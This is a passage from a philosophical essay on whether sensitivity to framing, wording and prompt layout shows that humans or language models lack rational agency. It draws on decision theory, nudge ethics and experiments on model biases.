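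After fitting these values, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* for new cases from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also used the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. In the best models, a single stated probability was over 90% as useful as all the other answers combined.

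The decision prompts also come close to a two-sided test. One prompt says to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Another says that missing a case is four times as costly as an unnecessary test. A third offers a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not. If the probability is *p*, the bet is worth taking when

4*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 20%

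For someone who cares only about the average result, all three prompts set the same threshold, so the choice of wording doesn't matter, but changing the threshold from 20% to 5% is relevant.

In weaker models, the inferred threshold depended on the wording as well as the stated numbers. These models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. The framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were closer to the stated ones than those of the weaker models shown for comparison. Smolin and Wilder don't call the differences irrational, since someone who dislikes risk could reasonably want better odds for a bet.

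The beliefs can also vary between runs. In a separate experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five pieces of reasoning about each case, then gave five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. A belief inferred from one run may therefore differ from the one the same model would act on in another.

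"Belief" here means only something that predicts behavior. A simple calculator would also pass the test if it combined a patient's age and blood pressure into a risk score and then applied the stated threshold. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

The test also holds constant many of the irrelevant features that earlier experiments varied. All 16 prompts describe a given patient in the same words and layout. If the layout made a model overestimate the risk, all its answers would shift together and the model would look just as coherent. Researchers could check for this by rearranging the patient's details in one version, changing a relevant fact such as age in another, and comparing how much *z* changes.

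## Whether similar biases count against human rationality

People also change their choices when only the wording changes, and philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about whether this makes them irrational. The dispute is over whether rationality requires people to make the same choice when the same options are described differently.

### The invariance principle

Decision theorists disagree about a lot, but nearly all of them accept that preferences should depend on outcomes and not on the words for them. They call this the invariance principle, or extensionality. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ describe the same outcome, then for any alternative *A*,

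a rational person prefers *d*₁ to *A* exactly when they prefer *d*₂ to *A*

*Framing Effects*, an overview of the psychological research, notes that people commonly take such effects as evidence of incoherence in human decisions. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Rational preferences obey the invariance principle.
2. The two wordings in a framing experiment describe the same outcomes.
3. People choose differently under the two wordings.
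4. So their preferences aren't rational.

In most of these experiments each person sees only one wording, so nobody contradicts themselves. But the wordings are assigned at random, so if 80% of people choose a gamble under one wording and 30% do under the other, we can infer that at least half of all participants would have chosen differently if they had read the other version.

One argument for the principle is that people who violate it can lose money. Suppose a customer will pay $1 to swap a gamble for a safe option when a trader describes both as gains, and $1 to swap back when the trader describes both as losses. By alternating the descriptions, the trader can collect $2 per round and leave the customer with the same gamble.

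Tversky and Kahneman called invariance "normatively indispensable" in 1986. They also thought that a theory had to account for framing effects to describe human choice accurately, so they concluded that no single theory could describe both how people choose and how they should choose.

### Slips and competence

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that experiments could never show people to be irrational. He borrowed the distinction linguists draw between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge. A fluent English speaker who garbles a sentence when tired has made an error of performance. Cohen thought that errors in reasoning were errors of performance too.

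Part of his reason was that we can justify a rule of inference only by checking it against people's considered intuitions about particular cases. A psychologist who wants to describe people's reasoning competence has to start from the same intuitions, so that competence will match the standards of good reasoning. Any gap between the standards and people's answers must then come from tiredness, distraction or something similar.

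Cohen's account makes it too hard for people to be wrong. If most people still believed, after careful reflection, that a fair coin was due to land heads after a run of tails, his account would seem to make this a correct rule of inference, even though it is a well-known mistake about probability.

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested a different part of the argument in research they reviewed in 2000. If errors are momentary slips, a person's errors on different tasks should be unrelated. For example, if everyone is equally competent and has a 20% chance of slipping on each task, the correlation between errors on any two tasks is zero. But if half the people go wrong 35% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, the overall error rate is still 20%, while the correlation rises to 0.14.

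Stanovich and West found correlations that random slips can't produce. Scores on several reasoning tasks correlated with each other at about 0.25 to 0.40. In one experiment with over 500 students, a combined score on seven tasks correlated at 0.55 with scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test.

Cohen could answer this objection, because he sometimes counted lasting limits, such as poor working memory, as failures of performance too. A person could then know the right principles but regularly lack the memory to apply them. But a correlation of 0.55 means that test scores account for only about 30% of the variation in reasoning scores, and some students with modest test scores gave the standard answers. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 for individual probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks, so much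 of the variation must have other causes.

Some evidence does suggest that people have a rational competence that their errors hide. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, points out that people are much better at recognizing a rational conclusion than at producing one. He suggests that they often leave out part of the problem when they try to solve it themselves. If so, a wrong answer may come from an incomplete picture of the problem rather than a bad rule of inference.

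Stanovich and West also used individual differences to ask whether the standard answers are correct. They drew on a 1974 paper by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who argued that it counts in a principle's favour if people accept it more readily the better they understand it. When students saw both versions of the disease problem, most answered consistently, and those who did had higher test scores than those who didn't. Other researchers found that framing effects shrank when people had to take more time or justify their choices. These results suggest that people accept invariance as a standard when they think harder, and that those who break it are making a mistake.

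The same method gives a strange result for another famous problem. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If someone picked at random tests positive, how likely is it that they have the disease? Among 1,000 people, there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is

1 / (1 + 50) ≈ 2%

But students who gave an answer above 90% had higher test scores than those who answered below 10%. Stanovich and West think such results may mean that experimenters are applying the wrong standard. It seems more likely that able students can also share a mistake, since the problem states that the person was picked at random. So the higher scores of people who resist framing are some evidence for invariance, but not proof.

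### Heuristics that suit their environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects the assumption that being rational mainly means being consistent. On his view, known as ecological rationality, a heuristic (a simple rule that ignores some of the available information) is rational if it serves people's goals in the environment where they normally use it. *Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, a chapter that defends this approach, criticizes research on biases for implicitly treating limited reasoning power as irrationality.

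Gigerenzer's best-known example is the recognition heuristic: if you recognize only one of two cities, guess that it is the bigger one. This works because newspapers and conversations mention big cities more often. Suppose the rule is right 80% of the time, that people who recognize both cities choose correctly 60% of the time, and that they are right half the time when they recognize neither. Someone who has heard of every city on a long list can never use the rule and scores 60%. Someone who has heard of half of them can use it on about half of the pairs, so their score is

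0.5 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% = 67.5%

When judging which of two cities is larger, a person who knows less can do better by choosing the more famous one. An experimenter could easily make this rule fail by choosing pairs in which the famous city is smaller, but this wouldn't show that using it was foolish in ordinary life.

Framing effects might be defended in a similar way. Someone with just enough food for the winter has good reason to refuse a gamble that could leave them short, while someone already short of food may have good reason to gamble. In that environment, it makes sense to be cautious about gains and bold about losses. If words like "saved" and "lost" usually reflect people's actual circumstances, responding to the words will usually work too.

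But wording doesn't always reflect anything real. Advertisers and insurers choose descriptions to influence customers, and most people now encounter this routinely. Investors' behaviour is also hard to defend. They tend to sell shares that have risen and keep shares that have fallen, treating the purchase price as a reference point even though it often has no bearing on a share's future value. Economists say this habit loses people money. The stock market is the normal environment for these decisions, so the mistake can't be blamed on an artificial experiment.

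It can also be too easy to find an environment in which a mistake would have been sensible. Kahneman complained in 1981 that defenders of human rationality recognized only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". To avoid this charge, someone who calls a heuristic ecologically rational has to specify the environment in advance and measure how well the heuristic works there. Researchers can do this for the recognition heuristic by testing it on a list of real cities. Doing so is much harder for the disease problem, because few people choose between public health programs and there is no agreed measure of success.

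### What a speaker's wording reveals

Another reply is that the invariance principle is correct but framing experiments don't test it. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information. They call two descriptions information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker chose.

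A glass that is half full is also half empty, so the two descriptions are logically equivalent. But people are more likely to say "half full" when the glass started empty and "half empty" when it started full, so a listener can infer from the description how the glass probably started.

Suppose that speakers say "half full" 80% of the time when someone has been filling the glass and 40% of the time when someone has been drinking from it. In all other cases they say "half empty". If both histories are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' theorem gives

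*P*(filling | "half full") = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 67%

*P*(filling | "half empty") = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 25%

A waiter who hears that a guest's glass is half empty can infer that the guest has probably been drinking from it, and may bring more water. The waiter might not do so after hearing that the glass is half full. This difference is a framing effect by the usual definition, but it is not irrational.

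Attribute framing fits this account well. A shop assistant who calls minced beef 25% fat may be hinting that this is more fat than usual. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, considers whether such a hint is part of what the words mean or something listeners infer from the speaker's choice of words. Either way, the listener learns something from the frame.

Experimenters usually choose the wording at random, but participants don't know this and can reasonably treat it as they would in a normal conversation.

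It is less clear what the wording could reveal in the disease problem. Both versions state that the disease will probably kill everyone at risk, so neither frame should tell the reader anything new about the starting situation. The wording might still hint at a recommendation, since an official who favoured the safe program might describe it by the lives it would save. That could justify a small shift toward the program, but it is a weak reason for a large one when lives are at stake.

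Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, raises a more basic doubt about whether the descriptions in such experiments mean the same thing. He had argued earlier that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On this reading, the safe program saves 200 or more under the first wording and 200 or fewer under the second. The gamble saves 200 on average under both, so it would make sense to choose the safe program under the first wording and the gamble under the second. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeKay found a framing effect even with complete descriptions, which make the "at least" reading unlikely.

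In a better test of information leakage, researchers would tell some participants that a coin toss had determined the wording. If those participants understood and believed this, they could learn nothing about the speaker from the frame, so any remaining framing effect would need a different explanation.

### Macbeth's two descriptions

All these defences try to explain away an apparent conflict between someone's preferences. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2022 that such a conflict can be rational, even when the person knows that both descriptions refer to the same thing.

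His examples include Shakespeare's Macbeth, who is deciding whether to kill King Duncan. Macbeth would rather do his duty as Duncan's subject and host than murder the king. He would also rather bravely take the throne than back away from his ambition. Both are the same choice between killing Duncan and sparing him, so Macbeth prefers each option to the other, depending on how he describes them.

Bermúdez calls these preferences quasi-cyclical. Let *F*₁ and *F*₂ be two descriptions of an outcome *o*, and *A* an alternative. The person prefers *F*₁(*o*) to *A* and *A* to *F*₂(*o*), while knowing that *F*₁(*o*) and *F*₂(*o*) are the same outcome. This violates the invariance principle, but Bermúdez thinks it can still be rational because different descriptions bring out different reasons. Someone who saw Duncan's death only as a route to the throne would miss an important reason against it.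 In a complicated decision, a person who takes every reason seriously may therefore have preferences that depend on the description.

He doesn't extend this defence to the disease problem. Participants usually fail to notice that the two versions are equivalent, and they tend to revise their choices when someone points it out. Macbeth already knows that his descriptions refer to the same act, but he is still conflicted.

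Bermúdez also thinks that framing can help with self-control. In a 1975 experiment, children could have one treat immediately or wait for a bigger reward. Children encouraged to think of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" and pretzels as little brown logs waited 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for those who thought about how chewy or crunchy the treats were. Similarly, an adult might resist another drink by thinking of the choice as a victory over temptation. These examples show that changing a description can be useful, but not that it is rational to be sensitive to descriptions. Someone who hides biscuits from themselves is acting sensibly, but they only need to do so because their self-control is weak.

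Several critics deny that Macbeth has conflicting preferences. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. Macbeth likes one aspect of killing Duncan, the throne, and hates another, the betrayal. Suppose he values the throne at 10 and the betrayal at −12. The total is −2, so he prefers not to kill Duncan, whatever he calls the act. They accept that a frame can change how people see an aspect, but argue that this only changes the numbers in an ordinary trade-off.

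Ivanković (2022), in a review of Bermúdez's book *Frame It Again*, raises a similar worry by considering how preferences relate to action. Bermúdez's characters are mostly stuck in indecision. If their preferences led directly to action, a trader might exploit them, as in the example of paying $1 for every swap. If the preferences don't lead to action, they may be only considerations the characters weigh before forming a preference. Ivanković otherwise finds much of the book convincing, including its point that a single frame can hide important reasons.

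Bermúdez answers that people never choose between bare outcomes, only between outcomes under some description. But if "200 saved" and "400 dead" could count as different objects of preference, nobody who chose differently between them would be inconsistent. The philosopher John Broome made a similar point in 1990, that we can make any pattern of choices look consistent if we divide outcomes finely enough. We need some rule about which differences are worth caring about. Macbeth's descriptions seem to differ in a way that is, because loyalty and ambition are real considerations, while "saved" and "dead" describe the same people's fates.

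Other commentators think that Bermúdez concedes too much. Flusberg, Thibodeau and Holmes (2022), in *Even simple framing effects are rational*, argue that many framing effects come from sensible principles for interpreting what people say, which fits Sher and McKenzie's account. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, suggests that moral reasons may explain the shift in choices even in standard experiments such as the disease problem. He draws on non-consequentialist ethics, which holds that things other than an action's outcome can matter. For example, a reader might take "400 people will die" to mean that the program would kill them, and think it worse to kill people than to fail to save them. If the program only leaves them unprotected, this reader has misunderstood the problem. Their choice would be reasonable given what they believed, but it should change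 once they understand the program correctly.

Bermúdez makes a good case that a thoughtful person should consider a hard choice under several descriptions. It is less clear that the person should still have conflicting preferences after weighing everything.

### A test on professional philosophers

If framing effects are careless mistakes, expertise and reflection should reduce them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this on philosophers, who argue professionally about the kinds of cases used in the study. Their online experiment had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

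Each participant read two disaster scenarios modelled on the disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. One scenario described how many people would be saved and the other how many would die, and the order was random. The table shows how many participants chose the gamble in the first scenario they saw.

| Group | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
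| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 |
| Others | 43% | 83% | 40 |

The earlier formula for Cohen's *h* gives an effect of about 0.99 for philosophers and 0.86 for the others, compared with about 0.6 in large studies of the disease problem. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. But the 47-point gap between wordings among philosophers means at least 47% of them would have chosen differently with the other wording.

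Participants also judged two versions of the trolley problem, a standard puzzle in ethics. In the switch version, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. In the other version, the rescuer saves the five by pushing one person into the boxcar's path or dropping that person onto the track through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

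The order affected whether people gave both actions the same rating. When the switch came first, 24% rated it the same as pushing, compared with 45% when pushing came first. For the trapdoor, the figures were 46% and 70%. Philosophers showed about the same order effect as everyone else. Among those who specialized in ethics, the share giving equal ratings rose from 26% with the switch first to 56% with it second. The effect looks larger than in other philosophers, but with only 99 specialists in the comparison, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

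Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked a randomly chosen half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took longer than the others, with a median of 77 seconds on the first disaster scenario compared with 45. Reflection made people less likely to rate the two trolley cases the same, but it didn't measurably reduce framing or order effects.

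The 62% of philosophers who said they already knew about framing effects or loss aversion were not clearly less susceptible, and neither were the 13% who claimed expertise in them. Only about 65 people claimed expertise, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from it. The comparison between philosophers and non-philosophers is much more reliable because both groups were large.

These results don't mean that philosophers reason badly in general. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers did unusually well on maths problems with tempting wrong answers. Such problems have clear solutions, so people can learn from their mistakes, which they can't do with the trolley problem because nobody finds out whether their answer was right. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed that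 order affects moral philosophers' judgments.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman find that Mandel's "at least" reading, on which the experts were responding to something relevant, fits the results poorly. If people read the numbers that way, the wording should have had the same effect in both scenarios, but choices in the second were closer to an even split. Experts should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

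The order effect may partly come from people trying to be consistent. Someone who has just chosen the safe option because of the "saved" wording may notice that the next problem is similar and choose the safe option again. Noticing the similarity takes some reasoning, and that reasoning could have extended the first wording's influence to the second choice, even though the person was trying to treat like cases alike.

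The philosophers' general principles were more stable than their judgments about cases, but not completely stable. When asked whether it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect, 59% said yes after seeing the switch case first and 62% after seeing it second. But their views on whether it is worse to harm someone face to face depended on whether they had read about pushing or the trapdoor.

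### A flawless reasoner and an agent who can reason

The invariance principle is a standard for flawless reasoning, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are good evidence that even experts fall short of it. But rational agency is only a capacity to respond to reasons, and someone can have a capacity and sometimes use it badly, as a skilled pianist does when playing a wrong note.

Evidence could still count against the claim that people have this capacity. If a supposed pianist never managed to play a tune, we would stop believing that they could. Similarly, if people could never see that saving 200 out of 600 means that 400 die, even after a patient explanation, we would have grounds to doubt that they could reason about such choices. But people usually do see it. Most of Stanovich and West's students answered consistently when they saw both versions, and people tend to reconsider when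 someone points out that the versions are equivalent.

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, people can be responsible for their actions even if they often fail to act on reasons they recognize. A philosopher swayed by a description of lives "saved" may later recognize the mistake and correct it. Framing experiments that record only one answer from each person can't show whether someone has this ability.

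A bias isn't evidence of the ability to reason either. We know that philosophers can reason because they follow arguments, find mistakes in them and sometimes change their minds. We would know this just as well if they had never shown a framing effect.

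## The argument that prompting bypasses reason

Biases don't show that people lack the capacity to reason, so they don't automatically show this about models either. But someone could still argue that a prompt changes a model's answer in the way a drug changes a juror's verdict, without engaging any capacity to respond to reasons. Philosophers have discussed this kind of influence mainly in connection with nudges. Extending their debate to prompts gives the following argument, which is a reconstruction and not any one philosopher's wording:

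1. Irrelevant features of prompts often change models' answers.
2. An influence that works through features that aren't reasons bypasses reason.
3. Ordinary prompts work largely through such features.
4. So prompting often bypasses whatever rational agency a model has.

The conclusion of a bolder version, that models can't reason, doesn't follow from these premises. A sleeping pill can make a grandmaster play chess badly even though the grandmaster knows how to play. Saying that a prompt bypasses a model's reason also assumes that the model has a capacity to reason. The argument can therefore show at most that some prompts bypass this capacity, if models have it.

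The experiments on layout, order, anchors and wording leave little doubt that irrelevant features often change answers, though the effects of layout and order are usually smaller in current models. The argument's other two premises are more doubtful.

### Do nudges bypass reason?

Critics of nudges often claim that moving the salad to the front of the canteen influences people without giving them a reason to eat it. The philosopher John Doris holds that people's agency fails when the real cause of what they do is something they wouldn't accept as a reason if they knew about it. Few voters would accept being first on the ballot as a reason to vote for someone, so a vote that depends on ballot order fails this test. A model's answer that depends on a colon missing from the prompt would presumably fail it too.

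Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, argues that nudges typically do give people reasons. He counts a mechanism as a reasoning mechanism if its function is to respond appropriately to reasons, whether or not the person is aware of it. For example, people may take the first name on a ballot as an implicit recommendation, and following recommendations is often sensible. If officials drew the order by lot, there was no recommendation and the mechanism has misfired, but it is still a reasoning mechanism because its function is still to respond to reasons.

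In an experiment that Levy uses as an example, 54% of lung specialists ordered a scan after reading about a patient's symptoms, but 71% let the scan go ahead when they read that another doctor had already ordered it. The researchers attributed the 17-point difference to a bias toward leaving things as they are. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs, so the specialists had a reason to give it some weight.

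Levy accepts that people can misuse nudges. For example, a company might make a bad pension plan the default because customers tend to take defaults as advice. He thinks this is like lying to the customers, because it gives them a bad reason but doesn't bypass their reasoning.

Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, is sympathetic to this view but finds a gap in it. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy can say that the viewer's reasoning mechanism misfired. But we need to know how the mechanism works when it functions properly to tell a misfire from a process that was never reasoning. Levy describes it as fast, effortless and usually unconscious, but Parmer objects that these are only symptoms of the mechanism.

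In Parmer's account, a nudge triggers a disposition to decide by a simple rule, such as "take the first option that is good enough". Someone who uses the rule can still be reasoning well, provided they would drop it if they thought there was a better way to decide. A diner who takes the first acceptable dish, but would look further if they had an allergy, meets this condition.

Andreas Schmidt, another defender of nudges, answers two charges. One is that nudges harness irrationality, meaning they work through an irrational process. The other is that they subvert rationality, meaning they make people's decision-making less rational than it would otherwise be. Schmidt relies on the ecological view of rationality described earlier, which judges a way of deciding by how reliably it serves someone's goals in their environment. Grabbing whatever is at eye level isn't irrational if it usually gets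 people food they are happy with. If a canteen then puts healthy food at eye level, and the diners want to be healthy, the same habit serves them better than before.

In an earlier essay, Levy defended nudges that make people more receptive to evidence. Geoff Keeling replied that Levy hadn't shown that these nudges respect people's autonomy. This is a separate question from whether they bypass reason, since an influence could work through someone's reasoning and still fail to respect their right to make up their own mind.

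### The prison cafeteria

The philosopher Thomas Douglas tests both defences with cases in which the staff of a prison cafeteria want the prisoners to be healthier:

- **Salience Nudge.** The staff put the healthiest foods at eye level, where people are more likely to choose them.
- **Thirst Drug.** The staff spray a hormone into the air that makes the prisoners thirsty, so that they drink more water.
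- **Health Claims.** The staff tell the prisoners that broccoli is high in antioxidants or that spinach contains a lot of vitamins.

In the first two cases, the prisoners know what the staff are doing and why, but they have nowhere else to eat. The staff seem to treat the prisoners as rational in Health Claims but not in Thirst Drug. It is hard to explain this difference in a way that also classifies Salience Nudge correctly.

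Schmidt's defence seems to apply to the drug as well as the nudge. Drinking when thirsty usually serves people's goals, so the drug doesn't harness an irrational process. If the prisoners would benefit from more water, the drug also makes their decisions serve their goals better.

A spoken health claim works through the body, as the drug does, because it has to vibrate the prisoners' eardrums before they can consider it. Working through the body therefore doesn't distinguish the drug from the claim. Looking only at the last step before the decision doesn't distinguish them either, because the prisoners might notice their thirst, think about whether they want a drink and then decide to have one.

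A more promising explanation is that health claims give reasons and the drug doesn't. Levy could say that placing food at eye level also gives a reason, because it communicates a recommendation. Douglas doubts that people recognize this recommendation. Someone might assume that every café receipt they find on the pavement was dropped there to recommend the café. If one of them was, they would be right by luck, but they wouldn't have recognized the recommendation, because they would have assumed the same about any receipt. In an experiment Douglas cites, placing healthy food prominently worked equally well whether or not the researchers disclosed why they had done it. The customers seem to have responded to where the food was rather than to anyone's intentions.

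Levy could reply that people don't need to track the intention as long as they track the reason. Perhaps the nudge works better on prisoners who would benefit more from healthy food. But the drug could likewise work best on dehydrated prisoners, and then its effect would follow their reasons to drink quite closely. By this standard the drug gives reasons too, although spraying people with a hormone without their consent still doesn't seem to treat them as rational.

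Douglas leaves defenders of nudges to find a relevant difference or accept that some drugs treat people as rational, though he doesn't conclude that drugging prisoners is acceptable. One possible difference is that thirst normally indicates that the body needs water, but the drug makes prisoners thirsty whether or not they need it. A health claim about broccoli can also be false, but a prisoner can question it, ask for evidence or compare it with what they already know.

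### Which prompt effects bypass reason?

Levy and Douglas weren't writing about prompts, but the point about eardrums applies directly to language models. Almost any influence looks mechanical if we describe it in enough physical detail. A good argument and a stray colon both reach a model as tokens, and both change its answer through the same kind of arithmetic. This doesn't show that the argument works the same way as the colon, any more than vibrating eardrums show that a health claim works the same way as a loud noise.

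The debate also suggests that the second premise is too broad. An irrelevant feature can work through a capacity that normally responds to reasons, as when someone trusts a sincere but mistaken friend. In a better version, an influence would bypass reason when its effect doesn't depend on whether it provides, or at least appears to provide, a reason. We can then check whether each effect weakens when the apparent reason disappears.

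Anchoring partly passes this test in stronger models. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o showed clear anchoring about a third as often with a number from something like a slot machine as with one from a comparison question. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model misapplying its ability to take hints. The anchoring that remains with the slot machine is harder to explain this way, because its number is plainly not a hint about the answer.

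GPT-3.5's preference for certain option letters looks more like bypassing reason. Telling the model that the options were in random order didn't reduce the preference, even though a random order can't convey a recommendation. The model resembles the person with the receipts, who sees a recommendation whether or not anyone has made one.

A prompt's layout can help predict what text comes next without being evidence for any particular answer. A colon after "Answer" is more common in some kinds of document than in others, so it is relevant to predicting how a document continues. But it is no reason to think that a passage is about religion rather than gender. Whether sensitivity to layout counts as a failure to respond to reasons therefore depends on whether the model's task is to continue a document or to answer a question. If the task is to answer a question, the colon's effect seems to be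 a clear case of bypassing reason, provided the model has a capacity for reason that can be bypassed.

This is enough for the modest conclusion that some effects of prompts bypass reason. It doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use.

### How much of a prompt's effect comes from its content?

Suppose a model advises people on investments with either an 80% or a 20% chance of success. Each prompt describes the odds as a chance of success or as a chance of failure. The table shows invented percentages of "yes" answers.

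| Chance of success | Success wording | Failure wording |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90 | 70 |
| 20% | 30 | 10 |

Changing the odds changes the rate of "yes" by 60 points, and changing the wording changes it by 20. Statisticians usually compare such effects by their squares, which add up to the total variance in a simple design like this one. The share that comes from the content is

60² / (60² + 20²) = 3,600 / 4,000 = 90%

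Now suppose the model only sees investments with a 55% or 60% chance of success. The change in odds might then move its answers by 4 points, while the wording still moves them by 20. The content's share falls to

4² / (4² + 20²) = 16 / 416 ≈ 4%

The model is equally sensitive to wording in both cases. The share changed only because the experimenter chose investments that were more alike. The share of a prompt's effect that comes from its content therefore depends on which prompts the experimenter compares.

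The third premise is plausible for close decisions, but not for prompts in general. In ordinary use, prompts differ enormously in content, and the content explains nearly everything about which topic a model writes on. A request for a soup recipe gets a recipe and a question about tax gets an answer about tax, whatever the punctuation. The wording may explain a lot about a close decision, such as why a model advised against a borderline investment instead of saying it was uncertain.

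In Brittlebench, harmless edits accounted for a large share of the variation in whether models answered correctly. Their share of the variation in the answers themselves could be much smaller, so the result is weaker support for the premise than it may seem. For example, a model that always names the correct capital has no variation in correctness, even though its answers depend entirely on which country the question mentions.

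Other results also suggest that content usually matters more. In Song and colleagues' comparison, the best models nearly always chose the right option on questions they could already answer, whatever order the options were in, which they couldn't have done by choosing based on position. In Batorski and colleagues' experiment, plain instructions had much more effect than irrelevant prompts on the largest model, though not always on the smaller ones.

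However, a prompt's meaning can influence a model without giving it a reason. The passages about coming first steered models this way, and a question that names a wrong answer can also mislead a model. To measure how far a model responds to reasons, experimenters would have to separate changes that bear on the right answer from changes in layout and from changes in meaning that don't bear on it. The two-sided test described earlier could include all three.

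The premise is most plausible for prompts found by trial and error. A person who writes a prompt to explain a problem will mostly include relevant information. But a program that tries thousands of prompts will keep the highest-scoring one, whether it works by explaining the task or by exploiting a quirk of the model. The same is true of a person who rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want.

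### The reply from human parity

Someone who thinks that models may be rational agents can point out that people have similar weaknesses. The reply runs as follows, again as a reconstruction:

1. Irrelevant features often change people's judgments and choices.
2. People are still rational agents.
3. So being influenced by irrelevant features doesn't show that something isn't a rational agent.
4. Irrelevant features influence models in much the same way as people.
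5. So this influence is no evidence that models aren't rational agents.

The step to the third line is sound, because one kind of agent that is both rational and biased is enough to show that rationality and bias are compatible. But this doesn't establish that models are agents, since they could share a bias with agents without being agents themselves.

The last line also claims more than the third. Two things can be compatible even though one is evidence against the other. Suppose that 90% of rational agents show framing effects and so do 90% of systems that produce text without reasoning. Finding a framing effect would then tell us nothing about which kind of system we had found. But suppose that removing a colon would throw off only 5% of rational agents and 50% of the other systems. If we began by thinking that the two possibilities were equally likely, the probability that a system thrown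 off by a colon was a rational agent would fall to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%

These numbers are invented, and nobody has a representative sample of rational agents. The example shows why the reply depends on whether the effects in models resemble those in people.

Language models resemble people fairly closely in how they respond to framing and anchoring, but much less in how they respond to layout. It is hard to imagine a person going from almost always wrong to mostly right because someone removed the colons from a prompt. People also don't usually prefer an answer because it is labeled A.

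Supporters of the reply could say that layout affects something closer to reading than to reasoning. People make mistakes when they read bad handwriting, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. A layout change that looks trivial on the screen can produce different tokens, so it may disturb a model more than it would disturb a person. Researchers could test whether misreading is the cause by asking the model to restate the question before it answers. If it restates the question correctly in every layout but still gives different answers, misreading isn't the whole explanation.

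### Errors unlike human ones

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make the same mistakes as people. They gave seven models 12 problems, most of them classics from the psychology of reasoning, and posed each one ten times. They classed a wrong answer as human-like if it showed the bias the problem was designed to reveal. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

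| Model | Right answer with sound reasoning | Wrong answer | Share of wrong answers that were human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 19% | 22% |
| Claude 2 | 55% | 34% | 37% |
| Bard | 36% | 41% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 33% |
| Llama 2 70B | 15% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5% | 73% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3% | 78% | 22% |

In every model, most of the wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant may switch to the remaining one. The smallest Llama model wrote that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, then concluded that switching made no difference. In another problem, Google's Bard correctly explained why two letters needed checking but named only one in its answer.

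Three of the problems also came in easier versions, which people solve more often. The easier wording clearly helped most of the models on only one of the three. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the models may have seen the classic versions in training, which would give them an advantage on the harder wording.

These results weaken the parity reply for the models in question, but less than they seem to. People make arithmetic mistakes too, yet under the classification these mistakes count as unlike a human's unless they match the bias being studied. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also treat variation between runs as a kind of irrationality. A person who answered the same problem ten times would remember their earlier answers, so we don't know how consistent people would be without that memory.

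All seven models date from 2022 or 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The distinction between a high error rate and a human-like one still applies. A model that makes very strange errors might still reason, but differently from people. Its defenders couldn't then excuse those errors by pointing out that people make them too.

### Biases copied from human text

A model may make the same mistake as people for a different reason. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite earlier work that attributes models' human-like biases to their training text rather than to anything like a human mind. Experiments by Itzhak and colleagues also suggest that pretraining affects a model's biases more than instruction data does.

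If a model has only copied a bias, the resemblance isn't evidence that it reasons as people do. A recording of someone making a biased argument reproduces the bias without judging anything. This is a good objection to the view that human-like biases are evidence that models are agents.

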